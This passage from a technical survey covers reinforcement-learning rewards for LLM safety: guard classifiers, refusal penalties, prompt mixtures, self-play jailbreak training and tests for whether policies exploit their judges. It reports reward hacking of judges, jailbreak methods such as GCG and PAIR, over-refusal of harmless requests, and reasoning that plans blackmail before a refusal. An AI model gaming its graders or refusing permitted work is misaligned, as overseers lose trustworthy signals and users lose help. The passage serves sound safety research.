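| Answer | Helpfulness W | Rule | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in instructions | 3 | min(−10, 3) | −10 |
| Refusal | −1 | min(−5, −1) | −5 |
| Safe and useful | 2 | W | 2 |

The order is right for this request. Qwen's model card, *Qwen3 4B SafeRL*, describes the middle rule as a moderate penalty for "unnecessary refusals", but the formula penalises every refusal. The training prompts were all harmful, so it penalised only refusals of harmful requests, and any reduction in over-refusal had to come from generalisation.

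Some harmful requests have no useful safe answer. If someone asks for a nerve agent recipe, a short refusal is probably the best reply, but its reward is −5. A vague, off-topic reply with a helpfulness score of −3 gets a higher reward, as long as the guard doesn't label it a refusal.

The penalty also makes risky answers more worthwhile. Say the policy attempts a safe answer that would earn 2, but the guard flags such attempts with probability f. The attempt beats a refusal on average if

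$$-10f + 2(1-f) > -5$$

which holds whenever f is below 58%. Without the refusal penalty, the refusal would keep its score of −1 and the attempt would be worth it only if f were below 25%. The penalty therefore encourages the policy to attempt answers that are more likely than not to be flagged. This may be part of the reason that Qwen3-235B found so many unsafe answers, although the experiment had no run without the penalty to compare.

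The penalty isn't needed in this example, since the safe and useful answer already scores 2 and the refusal scores −1. A developer would do better to penalise only refusals of harmless requests and leave refusals of harmful ones to the helpfulness model, which requires including harmless prompts in the training data. The penalty makes more sense if the helpfulness model scores refusals too highly, or if the starting model refuses so often that it rarely produces anything else.

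### Results with other judges

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, made the opposite choice to Qwen. The policy gains a fixed amount if WildGuard labels its answer harmless and loses the same amount if not. It gains a second fixed amount if it correctly refuses or answers, and loses that amount otherwise. Refusing is correct only for prompts that WildGuard labels harmful. In their main method, self-play, the same model also rewrites prompts as attacks and earns rewards when those attacks succeed against it.

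They used an algorithm that compares rewards across a batch rather than within one prompt's group, so a group whose responses are all unsafe can still produce a training signal. Lee and colleagues instead used GRPO with WildGuard's probabilities. Their reward was 1 − p for harmful prompts and 1 minus the refusal probability for the rest. The two figures in their row come from runs that differ only in random seed.

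| Policy and reward | Attack success on HarmBench | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, WildGuard's probability | 28.7% → 4.0% and 6.3% | 92.0% → 90.4% in both | 40.3% and 45.2% against the starting model |
| Qwen2.5-14B, WildGuard's labels, fixed prompts | 13.1% → 8.3% | 95.6% → 96.8% | 36.9% → 22.5% |
| The same with supervised examples | 13.1% → 8.4% | 95.6% → 96.9% | 36.9% → 35.5% |
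| Qwen2.5-7B, WildGuard's labels, self-play with supervised examples | 27.8% → 16.1% | 94.8% → 96.0% | 33.4% → 34.9% |
| The same with Qwen3Guard's labels | 27.8% → 14.2% | 94.8% → 94.9% | 33.4% → 33.8% |

Liu and colleagues ran HarmBench with adversarial versions of its prompts, so the Llama row isn't directly comparable with the others. But within each row, the policy became safer with little change on XSTest.

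The Llama results are weaker on other tests. On the hard part of OR-Bench, refusals rose from 28.7% to 59.1% with one seed and fell to 19.6% with the other, so a developer who had done only one run could have concluded either that over-refusal got worse or that it improved. The StrongREJECT score, where lower is better, rose from 0.018 to 0.046 with one seed and to 0.031 with the other, which suggests that training led the policy to some harmful answers that WildGuard passes.

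The safety reward may have contributed little to Qwen2.5-14B's large drop on AlpacaEval. Self-play caused a similar drop when the model had to write private reasoning before each answer, but not without that requirement. Training on supervised examples at the same time, with answers from the starting model, recovered most of the lost score.

Replacing WildGuard with Qwen3Guard improved results on 8 of the 11 safety measures. WildGuard scored some of these tests, which should have favored a policy that had only learned to get favorable verdicts from WildGuard. The gains were small, and either guard seems good enough for this purpose.

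Even after training with Qwen3Guard's labels, Qwen2.5-7B still complied with 44.1% of WildJailbreak's adversarial harmful prompts, down from 86.4%. WildGuard judged Qwen3-4B-SafeRL's answers unsafe on only about 2% of that benchmark's prompts. But the Qwen team had trained its model on jailbreaks from WildJailbreak itself, while Liu and colleagues used WildJailbreak's plain prompts and attacks that their own model wrote. Some of Qwen3-4B-SafeRL's success is therefore probably due to familiarity with the style of the test.

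Adding a helpfulness score can undo much of the damage that a safety-only reward does to helpfulness. Lee and colleagues tested this with Jev, a commercial judge that returns probabilities. Without a helpfulness term, the trained Llama model won only 22.7% and 34.1% of AlpacaEval comparisons with its starting version. Adding the term on harmless and general prompts raised these win rates to 59.4% and 53.2%, and attack success on HarmBench ended at 1.7% and 3.3%. The same change helped Qwen2.5-7B, but that model still lost more comparisons than it won.

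A developer can also do without a dedicated guard. Han asked a frozen general-purpose model, Qwen3.5-4B, whether an answer gives harmful help, refuses or is useful, and read off its probabilities. For harmless prompts, the reward was a weighted sum:

$$r = 0.65\, p_{\text{useful}} + 0.35\,(1 - p_{\text{refusal}})$$

The policy was a 2-billion-parameter model that accepts images. Han trained it on only 120 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones. The four sampled answers to each harmful prompt had received mixed verdicts. With ordinary GRPO, the model gave harmful answers to 8.9% of held-out adversarial prompts and refused 1.3% of harmless prompts.

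The probabilities ranked answers well, which is all that GRPO needs, but they didn't match the true rates. On harmless prompts, the judge's average refusal probability was 18%, while the true refusal rate was 2%. A Lagrange multiplier that limits refusals to 10% would therefore keep penalizing them even though the true rate was already below the limit. Han corrected the scores with a curve fitted to labelled training answers and used the corrected values only for the constraint and its penalty. Harmful answers then fell to 4.8%, compared with 7.6% for the same constraints on the raw scores. About 200 labels per question removed nearly all of the error, so a developer who combines a guard with a constraint should label at least that many answers before training.

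## Choosing prompts and rewards that limit over-refusal

Qwen's guard-only policy trained on nothing but harmful prompts and learned to refuse almost everything in the test. Part of the fault lies with the prompts. If every training prompt is harmful, a policy that refuses everything earns the same reward as one that refuses only harmful requests, and refusing everything is easier to learn. Other kinds of prompt make the two rules earn different rewards:

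| Rule the policy might learn | Harmful prompts | Ordinary harmless prompts | Harmless prompts that look harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | High reward | Low reward | Low reward |
| Refuse whatever looks harmful | High reward | High reward | Low reward |
| Refuse only what is harmful | High reward | High reward | High reward |

A policy that refuses everything loses reward on ordinary prompts, such as requests for poems and recipes. But a policy that refuses any request containing "shoot" or "kill" could still earn nearly full reward on them. To penalise that policy, training also needs harmless prompts that look harmful (lookalikes).

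The harmless prompts also need their own reward. A refusal gets the highest safety score whatever the request, so adding harmless prompts without changing the reward would achieve little. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) uses a judge that scores answers to harmful prompts for safety and answers to harmless prompts for helpfulness.

### TARS

Kim and colleagues ran the most detailed study of prompt mixtures. Their method, TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety), trains Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, to reason before it answers.

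The first stage is light fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1 wrote four reasoning traces and answers for each of 1,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, Aegis 2.0 and SafeEdit. Removing empty traces left about 3,600 examples. These were meant to teach the format and a variety of ways to reason, so they didn't need to be perfectly safe. Heavier fine-tuning led to a worse balance of safety and compliance after reinforcement learning, apparently because it made the model's answers less varied.

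The second stage is choosing prompts for reinforcement learning. The harmful ones came from WildJailbreak, Aegis 2.0 and automated attacks on the fine-tuned model. The harmless ones were ordinary instructions from UltraFeedback and, in equal number, lookalikes from the easier part of OR-Bench. Each run used 2,000 prompts in one of five mixtures:

| Harmful share | Harmful prompts | Ordinary prompts | Lookalikes |
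|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 900 | 900 |
| 30% | 600 | 700 | 700 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 70% | 1,400 | 300 | 300 |
| 90% | 1,800 | 100 | 100 |

The third stage is GRPO with a split reward. On harmful prompts, OpenAI's Moderation API gives the answer a score from 0 to 1 in each harm category. If m is the highest of these scores, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m < 0.1 \\ 1 - m & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

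An answer with a top score of 0.05 therefore gets a reward of 1, and one with 0.4 gets 0.6. On harmless prompts, the open reward model GRM scores how well the answer does the task, and a sigmoid function converts that score to a number between 0 and 1. Either reward is zero if the reasoning isn't in the right format.

Kim and colleagues measured safety with four kinds of attack on HarmBench and compliance with XSTest's harmless prompts. Across the five mixtures, compliance was highest with 10% harmful prompts and lowest with 90%. As the harmful share rose, safety increased and the reasoning got shorter. A developer can therefore adjust the mixture to trade safety against compliance, but still has to decide how much over-refusal to accept.

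Their figures for the 50% mixture work out to about 90% safe answers under GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to find a string that makes it comply. Under PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewording the request, about 94% of answers were safe. A model fine-tuned on R1's answers to the same prompts answered safely about 82% of the time under GCG and at most 74% under PAIR. Changing the mixture had little effect on the safety of models trained by fine-tuning or DPO, so a ratio that works for reinforcement learning may not suit other methods.

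Because the total stayed at 2,000 prompts, adding harmful ones meant removing harmless ones. The 90% run had only 100 lookalikes, which may be why it refused so much. A developer with more data could keep all 1,800 harmful prompts and add harmless ones, but the experiment didn't include such a run.

Leaving out harmless prompts that look harmful increased refusals without improving safety, most clearly in the mixtures with at least 50% harmful prompts. The case for splitting the reward is weaker. When the team also used GRM on harmful prompts, the balance between safety and compliance was about as good, but the policies covered a narrower range of trade-offs, so the split mainly gives the developer more control over that balance.

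### Collapse on harmful prompts

The policy that Kim and colleagues trained on harmful prompts alone refused even innocent questions. When asked how to shoot a goal in football, it produced a reasoning trace which stated that someone might get hurt and that instructions would be risky even if the question was about a video game. It then refused to explain and offered to discuss the rules instead. The policy trained on the 50% mixture gave a long answer on technique and timing. When the fine-tuning data contained empty reasoning traces, the harmful-only policy learned to skip the reasoning and just apologise.

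How much a policy over-refuses after training depends on the starting model. Chen and colleagues ran ordinary GRPO on four reasoning models using the same training data. Afterward, two Qwen3 models refused 0.8% and 2.0% of XSTest's harmless prompts, while the refusal rate of an 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0.4% to 25.6%.

Their remedy combines a split reward with an extra KL penalty on harmless prompts only. This makes sense because the developer wants to keep most of the starting model's behaviour on harmless prompts and change its behaviour on harmful ones. The extra penalty had a weight of 1, compared with 0.001 for the ordinary KL penalty in TARS.

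| Changes to Qwen3-8B's training | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|
| Neither | 14.4% |
| KL penalty on harmless prompts | 7.8% |
| Split reward | 6.6% |
| Both | 1.2% |

The same comparison is less reliable on safety. Its average error for the run with neither change is 2.36%. In the main results, that average covers four tests, including XSTest. A 14.4% refusal rate on one of them would alone make the average at least 3.6%, so the two figures are inconsistent if the comparison uses the same average.

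### SEAR: separate credit for reasoning and answers

Kim and Kumar built on TARS because they suspected that models often settle on a response before reasoning, so that the reasoning is only a "rubber stamp". They tested four open models on 1,000 harmful prompts. The reasoning rarely considered how to carry out the request, and when it did, the answer tended to be harmful too.

SEAR (Safety Exploration through Adversarial Reasoning) rewards the policy for exploring the harmful reading of a harmful prompt and then giving a safe answer. Working out what the harmful version would involve is meant to help the policy recognise when a request is innocent. The reward for the reasoning is its highest moderation score, capped at 0.3 so that more harmful reasoning earns nothing extra. The reward for the answer is 1 minus the answer's highest moderation score. On harmless prompts, the reward is the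 average of a helpfulness score from the open reward model Skywork and a refusal check by GPT-5-mini.

Training used equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Lookalikes made up only 10% of the harmless prompts, compared with half in TARS.

Simply adding the two rewards made training unstable. In ordinary GRPO, a single advantage applies to every token of the output, so the policy can't tell which part earned the reward. Take two invented outputs for the same harmful prompt:

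| Output | Reasoning reward | Answer reward | Sum | Advantage from the sum | Separate advantages (reasoning, answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: explores, then gives a slightly harmful answer | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0 | +1, −1 |
| B: doesn't explore, gives a safe answer | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | −1, +1 |

The policy learns nothing from this pair under a summed reward, but separate credit lets training reinforce A's reasoning and B's answer, the combination Kim and Kumar want.

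In their experiment with the summed reward, the answers soon became nearly as safe as possible, and after that most of the remaining reward came from more harmful reasoning. That reasoning spread to harmless prompts, where the answers became less helpful. When the team instead updated only on outputs whose answers weren't yet fully safe, the reasoning became less harmful than at the start. Both rewards stayed under control only when the team computed separate advantages for the reasoning and the answer.

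Even then, the policy's behaviour varied between checkpoints and between runs, so the team averaged the weights of four runs. It did the same for its own baselines. The results combine safety under PAIR and GCG with compliance on XSTest and two other sets of harmless prompts, Fortress and FalseReject:

| Model | Combined score |
|---|---|
| SEAR, 1.5B | 0.930 |
| Summed rewards, 1.5B | 0.910 |
| TARS, 7B | 0.909 |
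| The team's reproduction of TARS, 1.5B | 0.892 |

The fairest comparison is between SEAR and the reproduction, since both used the same data and starting model. SEAR scores higher, but the combined score is a quadratic mean of the safety and compliance rates, which favours models whose rates are unequal. A policy with 100% safety and 80% compliance would score 0.906, slightly more than one with 90% on both, and a policy that refused everything would still score 0.707. Developers should check each rate before concluding that SEAR refuses less.

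SEAR also gave safer answers when an attacker wrote the start of its reasoning. On the ClearHarm prompts, its answers had an average safety score of 0.901, compared with 0.869 for the TARS reproduction and 0.610 for Qwen3-1.7B. The version with summed rewards scored nearly as high, at 0.894. The Moderation API scored both the training and this test, so the gains could be smaller under another judge.

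With SEAR, the reasoning itself can be harmful. In one example, the policy planned how to threaten a blackmail victim before refusing. This rules SEAR out for products that show users the reasoning, and it conflicts with rewards like Qwen's that require the guard to judge the reasoning safe too. For most developers, the gain is probably too small to justify the extra complexity.

### Replacing the Moderation API with an open guard

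TARS and SEAR both used OpenAI's Moderation API as the safety score, so neither is direct evidence about open classifiers. The mixture of prompts, the split reward and the separate credit for reasoning and answers should also work with open classifiers, because none depends on which model produces the safety score. Other studies have already used a split reward with open judges. Chen and colleagues used the reward model ArmoRM, and Lee and colleagues used WildGuard.

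The thresholds are less likely to carry over. TARS's 0.1 and SEAR's 0.3 suit the Moderation API's scale, but many guards give scores very close to 0 or 1. A developer should choose new thresholds by scoring a few hundred labelled answers with the guard. SEAR's cap needs particular care because it requires meaningful intermediate scores for reasoning text, which some guards judge badly.

In TARS, the Moderation API scored only the answer. A guard that also reads the prompt has more context, but it may flag a safe answer because the prompt was harmful. Testing the guard on pairs of answers to the same prompt, as described earlier for HaloGuard, would show whether it does.

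The helpfulness term doesn't need a commercial model either. GRM and Skywork are open reward models, and WildGuard or Qwen3Guard can detect refusals in place of GPT-5-mini. Lee and colleagues' helpfulness term raised AlpacaEval scores even though the trained policies gave shorter answers than the starting models, so the gains weren't just a reward for length.

### Safe completions

TARS's safety score treats a refusal and a useful safe answer to a harmful prompt alike. Qwen's hybrid reward separates them by penalising refusals. OpenAI's safe-completion reward separates them by multiplying safety by helpfulness, as in the toy example at the start, and also accounts for how bad a violation is.

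Yuan and colleagues give an answer a safety score of 1 if it follows the safety policy, 0 if it violates the policy severely, and something in between if the violation is minor. Suppose an answer to the user who wants to get into an ex-partner's email account hints at how such break-ins usually work. If its helpfulness is 0.7 and its safety is 0.5, its reward is the product, 0.35. The safe and useful answer gets 0.5 and a curt refusal gets 0.1. With a yes-or-no safety judge, the hint would get 0.7 if it passed, the highest reward of any answer, or 0 if it failed, the same as full instructions.

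Because the helpfulness score also credits a well-explained refusal, the policy has something useful to do even when no safe partial answer exists.

OpenAI also had to change its written rules. The old rules on wrongdoing depended mainly on whether the user was asking for advice or instructions, while the new ones depend on whether the answer would make harm materially easier. For example, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not detailed guidance. It should still refuse if the user states a clear intention to cause harm.

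Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, the version with safe-completion training was safer on dual-use prompts (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) and about as safe on the rest. The researchers also compared o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse, with GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking was safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but the two models differ in many ways besides safety training.

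Outside reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's rules:

| Comparison | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled: safe completions against refusal training | 90% against 87% | 53% against 30% |
| GPT-5 Thinking against o3 | 90% against 85% | 56% against 32% |

GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were also less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe answers were of moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

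The evidence on over-refusal is less direct because none of these measures is a refusal rate on benign prompts. In the controlled comparison, the helpfulness of safe answers, scored from 1 (a flat refusal) to 4 (a fully helpful answer), rose by more than a point for malicious prompts but only slightly for benign ones. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from better replies to malicious prompts.

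To copy this reward with open models, a developer needs a safety score that reflects severity. A cost model can provide one if the developer rescales its scores to between 0 and 1. A simpler option, which none of these studies tested, is to give Qwen3Guard's "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe" labels the values 1, 0.5 and 0. The helpfulness model also has to rate a thoughtful refusal above a curt one, which is easy to check on a few dozen examples.

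### Self-play with a guard's labels

A fixed set of prompts can't cover every disguise that users will try, so Liu and colleagues had the policy attack itself and used WildGuard to label the outcomes. Half of the 26,000 starting prompts were harmful and half were harmless. The policy disguises the harmless ones too, so refusing every disguised prompt would lower its reward. An extra reward for preserving each prompt's original intent stops the mix of harmful and harmless prompts from shifting.

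The results below are for the trained policy when answering. All five runs also included supervised examples.

| Starting model | Complied with harmful jailbreaks | Answered harmless prompts in jailbreak style | Answered XSTest's harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 99.2% → 96.6% | 87.2% → 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 94.8% → 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 99.2% → 96.9% | 95.6% → 96.3% |
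| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% | 92.4% → 94.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training removed | 99.1% → 24.0% | 99.2% → 80.6% | 98.8% → 92.0% |

The first two columns come from WildJailbreak. After training, all five models answered fewer of the harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, and the model that started without safety training went from refusing almost none to refusing about one in five. XSTest alone would not have shown this, because over-refusal on it fell in four of the five models. Harmless lookalikes therefore need to imitate the jailbreak style of harmful prompts as well as their vocabulary.

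For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on fixed prompts with the same kind of supervised examples. That policy complied with 50.5% of the harmful jailbreaks and answered 98.8% of the harmless ones. The self-play policy complied with 37.2% and answered 96.9%, so it was considerably safer and refused only slightly more harmless prompts.

Private reasoning before each answer mattered a lot for Llama 3.1 8B. Without it, the model answered only 52.8% of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts after self-play. Resistance to multi-turn attacks improved less than resistance to single-prompt attacks. One multi-turn attack still succeeded against the 7B Qwen model 80% of the time, down from 88%.

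Other teams train separate models as attacker and defender. *MAGIC* (2026) and *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) both report that the defender became safer without becoming less helpful. *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) replaces the attacker with a second model that suggests improvements to the answer. This reduced both unsafe answers and needless refusals, but the second model has to keep running after training.

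### A procedure for choosing the mixture

An even mix of harmful and harmless prompts is a sensible starting point. SEAR and Liu and colleagues both used it, and it was the middle of TARS's range. *CHASE* (2026) also calls for a 1:1 ratio in supervised fine-tuning, though it found harmless examples unnecessary during GRPO. The TARS results suggest this won't hold for every model.

1. Before training, measure how often the starting model gives harmful answers to harmful prompts and how often it refuses ordinary prompts and lookalikes. Take the test lookalikes from a different source than the training ones, as Kim and colleagues did with XSTest and OR-Bench.
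2. Build a first mixture of 50% harmful prompts, 25% ordinary ones and 25% lookalikes. Include disguised prompts in both the harmful and the harmless half.
3. Check the labels, since they decide which reward applies. A harmful prompt in the harmless half can reward the policy for complying. Chen and colleagues' reward limits the damage because an answer to a harmless prompt can't earn more than its safety score.
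4. Do short runs with 30%, 50% and 70% harmful prompts, ideally keeping the number of lookalikes the same. Choose the smallest harmful share that meets the safety target.
5. Repeat the chosen run with another random seed before relying on it.

During training, the following signs suggest that the mixture or the reward is wrong:

| Sign | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The safety reward levels off while answers or reasoning get much shorter | Collapse into refusal | Add harmless prompts with a helpfulness reward |
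| The policy refuses lookalikes but answers ordinary prompts | It is reacting to alarming words or to the style of jailbreaks | Add lookalikes with the same words or style |
| Refusals rise on ordinary prompts too | Too many harmful prompts, or too much drift from the starting model | Lower the harmful share or add a KL penalty on harmless prompts |
| Harmful answers stay common | Too few harmful prompts, mislabelled prompts, or groups in which every answer is harmful | Check the labels and the groups first, then raise the harmful share |
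| Blank or off-topic answers to harmful prompts | The safety score gives them full marks | Multiply safety by helpfulness |
| The policy swings between refusing too much and complying with harmful requests | The safety reward and the refusal penalty are about equally strong | Make safety the stronger of the two |

The swings in the last row occurred in early experiments for *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026), which trained a model on images and text. Safety had to have a much larger weight there than the penalty for over-refusal. With a split reward, the two goals mostly apply to different prompts, so the developer can adjust the balance by changing the mix of prompts instead.

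## Checking whether training exploits the classifier

Every reward described so far depends on a judge that makes mistakes. If the safety reward rises during training, the policy may be giving fewer harmful answers or more of the harmful answers that the judge misses. The reward curve looks the same either way, so a developer has to measure harm with something outside the reward.

### Over-optimisation

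Training against an imperfect judge usually helps at first, but later the judge's score can keep rising while real quality stalls or falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation and study it using a more trusted score that is not used in training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a separate reward model provided this score, standing in for human annotators. The score rose at first, roughly with the square root of the policy's KL distance from the starting model, and then declined.

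*Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives a clear example from training on medical questions. The trusted score and the training judge's score rose together until about step 240, when the trusted score peaked at 31.2%. The trusted score then fell while the judge's score climbed to 72%, and by step 600 the policy was worse than at step 240.

How far it is worth optimising depends on how much data the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an approximate upper limit on the true gain:

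$$\Delta \lesssim \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(pM)\}}$$

Here σ measures how much true quality varies between answers, K is the KL distance the policy may move, M is the number of human comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1% and M is 10,000, log(pM) is 4.6, so letting K grow beyond 4.6 risks over-optimisation without raising the limit. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit by only about 22%.

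In experiments where a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preferences, this kind of formula explained at least 97% of the variation in the results. Developers can't easily measure p, so they can't use the formula to calculate exactly when to stop training. But it still gives them a good reason to stop early when the cost model was trained on few comparisons.

### Which errors training finds

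GRPO can only reinforce answers that the policy samples, so a flaw in the judge does no damage if the policy never produces the bad answers that the judge accepts. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) therefore defines "exposure" as how often the starting policy gives a certain kind of bad answer multiplied by how often the judge accepts it.

Suppose a policy samples 256 answers per step. One kind of bad answer makes up 1% of them, and the judge accepts 90% of that kind. Another kind makes up 5%, and the judge accepts 40%. On average, the judge will wrongly reward about 2.3 answers of the rarer kind per step and 5.1 of the more common kind. The policy will probably exploit the more common kind first, even though the judge catches a larger share of it.

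Lyu and colleagues tested this on a 1.5B model that solved maths problems, with language models judging the answers. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy exploited a flaw in the judge, and it always started with the flaw that had the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone would have correctly predicted the first flaw in only 6 of those runs. However, the team had planted the bad answers in the fine-tuning data, and runs without planted answers showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Exposure also predicts only the first flaw, and in several runs the policy later exploited mainly a different one.

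All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard prompts, where a wrongly accepted answer is often the only one in its group to earn a reward. In a group of eight with a yes-or-no reward, that answer's advantage is about 2.6, compared with about 0.4 for each rewarded answer when seven of the eight earn the reward. The equivalent in safety training is a harmful prompt that the policy almost never answers safely, so those prompts deserve the closest checking.

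The judge's accuracy also matters. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school maths problems against judges that couldn't see the correct answers. The table shows results for a 0.5B policy on problems kept out of training:

| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
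| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |

Judges that were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones before training tended to pass fewer wrong answers at the end of training. Size is a less reliable guide, since the two 7B judges gave very different results. Wang also trained both policies by rewarding them for matching the correct answers. This raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the lack of progress under the judges wasn't just due to a weak training recipe. The 0.5B policy's gain was too small to detect, so only the drops in accuracy in its column are clear evidence against the judges.

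Such experiments are easy in maths because a program can check the answer. No program can check for harm in the same way, so testing whether training exploits a safety classifier has to rely on other judges and on people.

### Jev and WildGuard

*Jev-as-a-Reward*, by Lee and colleagues, is the most thorough test of safety judges under training. In its four-stage procedure, the developer fixes a confidence threshold, tests the judge offline, tracks harm during training with two judges that are not part of the reward, and has people audit a sample of answers.

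They applied it mainly to Jev, a commercial model that TypeSafe released on September 15, 2026. According to TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, the developer sends a text and a question, such as whether a statement is true, and gets back a probability instead of generated text. Jev runs only on TypeSafe's servers. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reports a price of $0.042 per million input tokens and notes that TypeSafe hasn't published the architecture or the training data. It also cites a test in which 4 of 510 labels changed when researchers sent the same inputs again.

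For comparison, Lee and colleagues also trained with WildGuard, which any developer can download and keep unchanged. A hosted judge can change when its owner releases a new version. This happened during the study, so the Llama 3.1 8B experiments used version 1.13.0 of Jev and the Qwen2.5-7B experiments used version 1.14.0.

### Fixing the threshold

Before training, the developer fixes the wording of the question and decides how confident a verdict must be to stand without a second opinion. If p is the judge's probability that an answer is harmful, its confidence is

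$$c = \max(p,\, 1-p)$$

Lee and colleagues chose the lowest threshold at which at least 95% of the confident verdicts were correct on 100 human-labelled answers from WildGuardTest. For Jev this was 0.93:

| Probability of harm | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.07 | Confidently safe |
| Between 0.07 and 0.93 | Uncertain; a stronger judge can take over |
| 0.93 or more | Confidently harmful |

Confident misses are the harmful answers in the top row, which no second judge will look at.

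The same rule gave WildGuard a threshold of 0.99. With only 100 answers, the threshold depends on a few errors. For Jev's next version, the rule would have given 0.86 instead of 0.93, but one or two answers accounted for the difference, so the team kept 0.93, which still met the 95% requirement. A developer who can label a few hundred answers will get a more stable threshold.

### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. If it is 95% confident in each of 100 verdicts and 85 of them are correct, the gap is 10 points. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps over all levels of confidence.

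Open guards tend to be overconfident. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence between 90% and 100%. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) of any guard it tested was 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on answers. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard was among the most accurate classifiers, but it had a high ECE and made many errors with a confidence above 90%.

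On the answers in WildGuardTest, Lee and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 1.4% for Jev, 4.9% for Llama Guard 3 and 5.6% for WildGuard. Jev is clearly the best calibrated of the three, but a well-calibrated classifier can still miss harmful answers with high confidence. Jev labeled roughly 1,300 of the 1,609 answers with high confidence, and only 30 of those labels (2.3%) were wrong. But all 30 were harmful answers labeled as safe, and they made up 11.2% of the 267 harmful answers in the set.

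### Testing the judge offline

The offline stage looks for such one-sided errors on human-labelled answers before any training. To compare the judges at equal cost, Lee and colleagues assumed that a stronger judge would handle the 19.4% of answers about which each judge was least confident:

| Judge | Harmful answers confidently missed | Harmless answers confidently flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 29 of 267 (10.9%) | 4 |
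| Jev | 30 of 267 (11.2%) | 0 |
| WildGuard | 33 of 267 (12.4%) | 1 |

The differences in misses are too small to matter, but the misses overlap heavily. Of Jev's 30 misses, Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 and WildGuard 16. If their errors were independent of Jev's, each would have missed about 3. Adding a second guard to the reward would therefore catch only about half of Jev's confident misses.

Raising Jev's threshold to 0.99 cut the misses to 1.9% of the harmful answers, but the stronger judge would then have to assess 63% of all answers. Lee and colleagues also added sentences to harmful answers, such as claims that the content was safe. This changed at most 1.7% of the verdicts and none of the confident ones, so simple additions like these don't seem to be a serious problem.

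When TypeSafe updated Jev, the team rescored all 4,324 offline examples for $0.14. The new version had 29 confident misses and agreed with the old one on at least 98.2% of the examples in each dataset. But an unchanged offline result isn't enough to approve the update, because training might expose different errors. Lee and colleagues recommend repeating the training test after an update, and repeating all four stages if the developer switches to another judge.

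### Share and amount

During training, two reference judges scored the policy's answers without affecting the reward. They were Qwen3Guard-8B and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Lee and colleagues counted an answer as passed harm if a reference judge called it harmful and the training judge confidently passed it. They then calculated two rates:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{passed harm}}{\text{all harmful answers}} \qquad \text{amount} = \frac{\text{passed harm}}{\text{all answers to harmful prompts}}$$

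These can move in opposite directions, as they did in the main run with Jev's probability as the reward. The counts below come from Qwen3Guard's verdicts and are scaled to 10,000 answers to harmful prompts:

| | First 50 steps | Steps 150–299 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 1,030 | 300 |
| Harmful answers that Jev confidently passed | 148 | 54 |
| Share | 14% | 18% |
| Amount | 1.48% | 0.54% |

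Training reduced both the harmful answers that Jev caught and those it missed, which is what safety training should do. The share of harmful answers that Jev missed rose because the ones it caught fell faster. A developer who looked only at that share would wrongly conclude that the policy was exploiting Jev.

The amount is therefore the better test. Under Lee and colleagues' rule, a run passes if the 95% confidence interval for the change in the amount lies entirely below zero, and fails if it lies entirely above. People have to audit the answers if the interval includes zero, and should also audit them if the amount rises significantly by the second reference judge's scores.

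The reference judges shouldn't be related to the judge used in the reward, because related judges could miss the same harmful answers. A developer who trains with Qwen3Guard could use WildGuard and gpt-oss-120b as references.

### What happened during training

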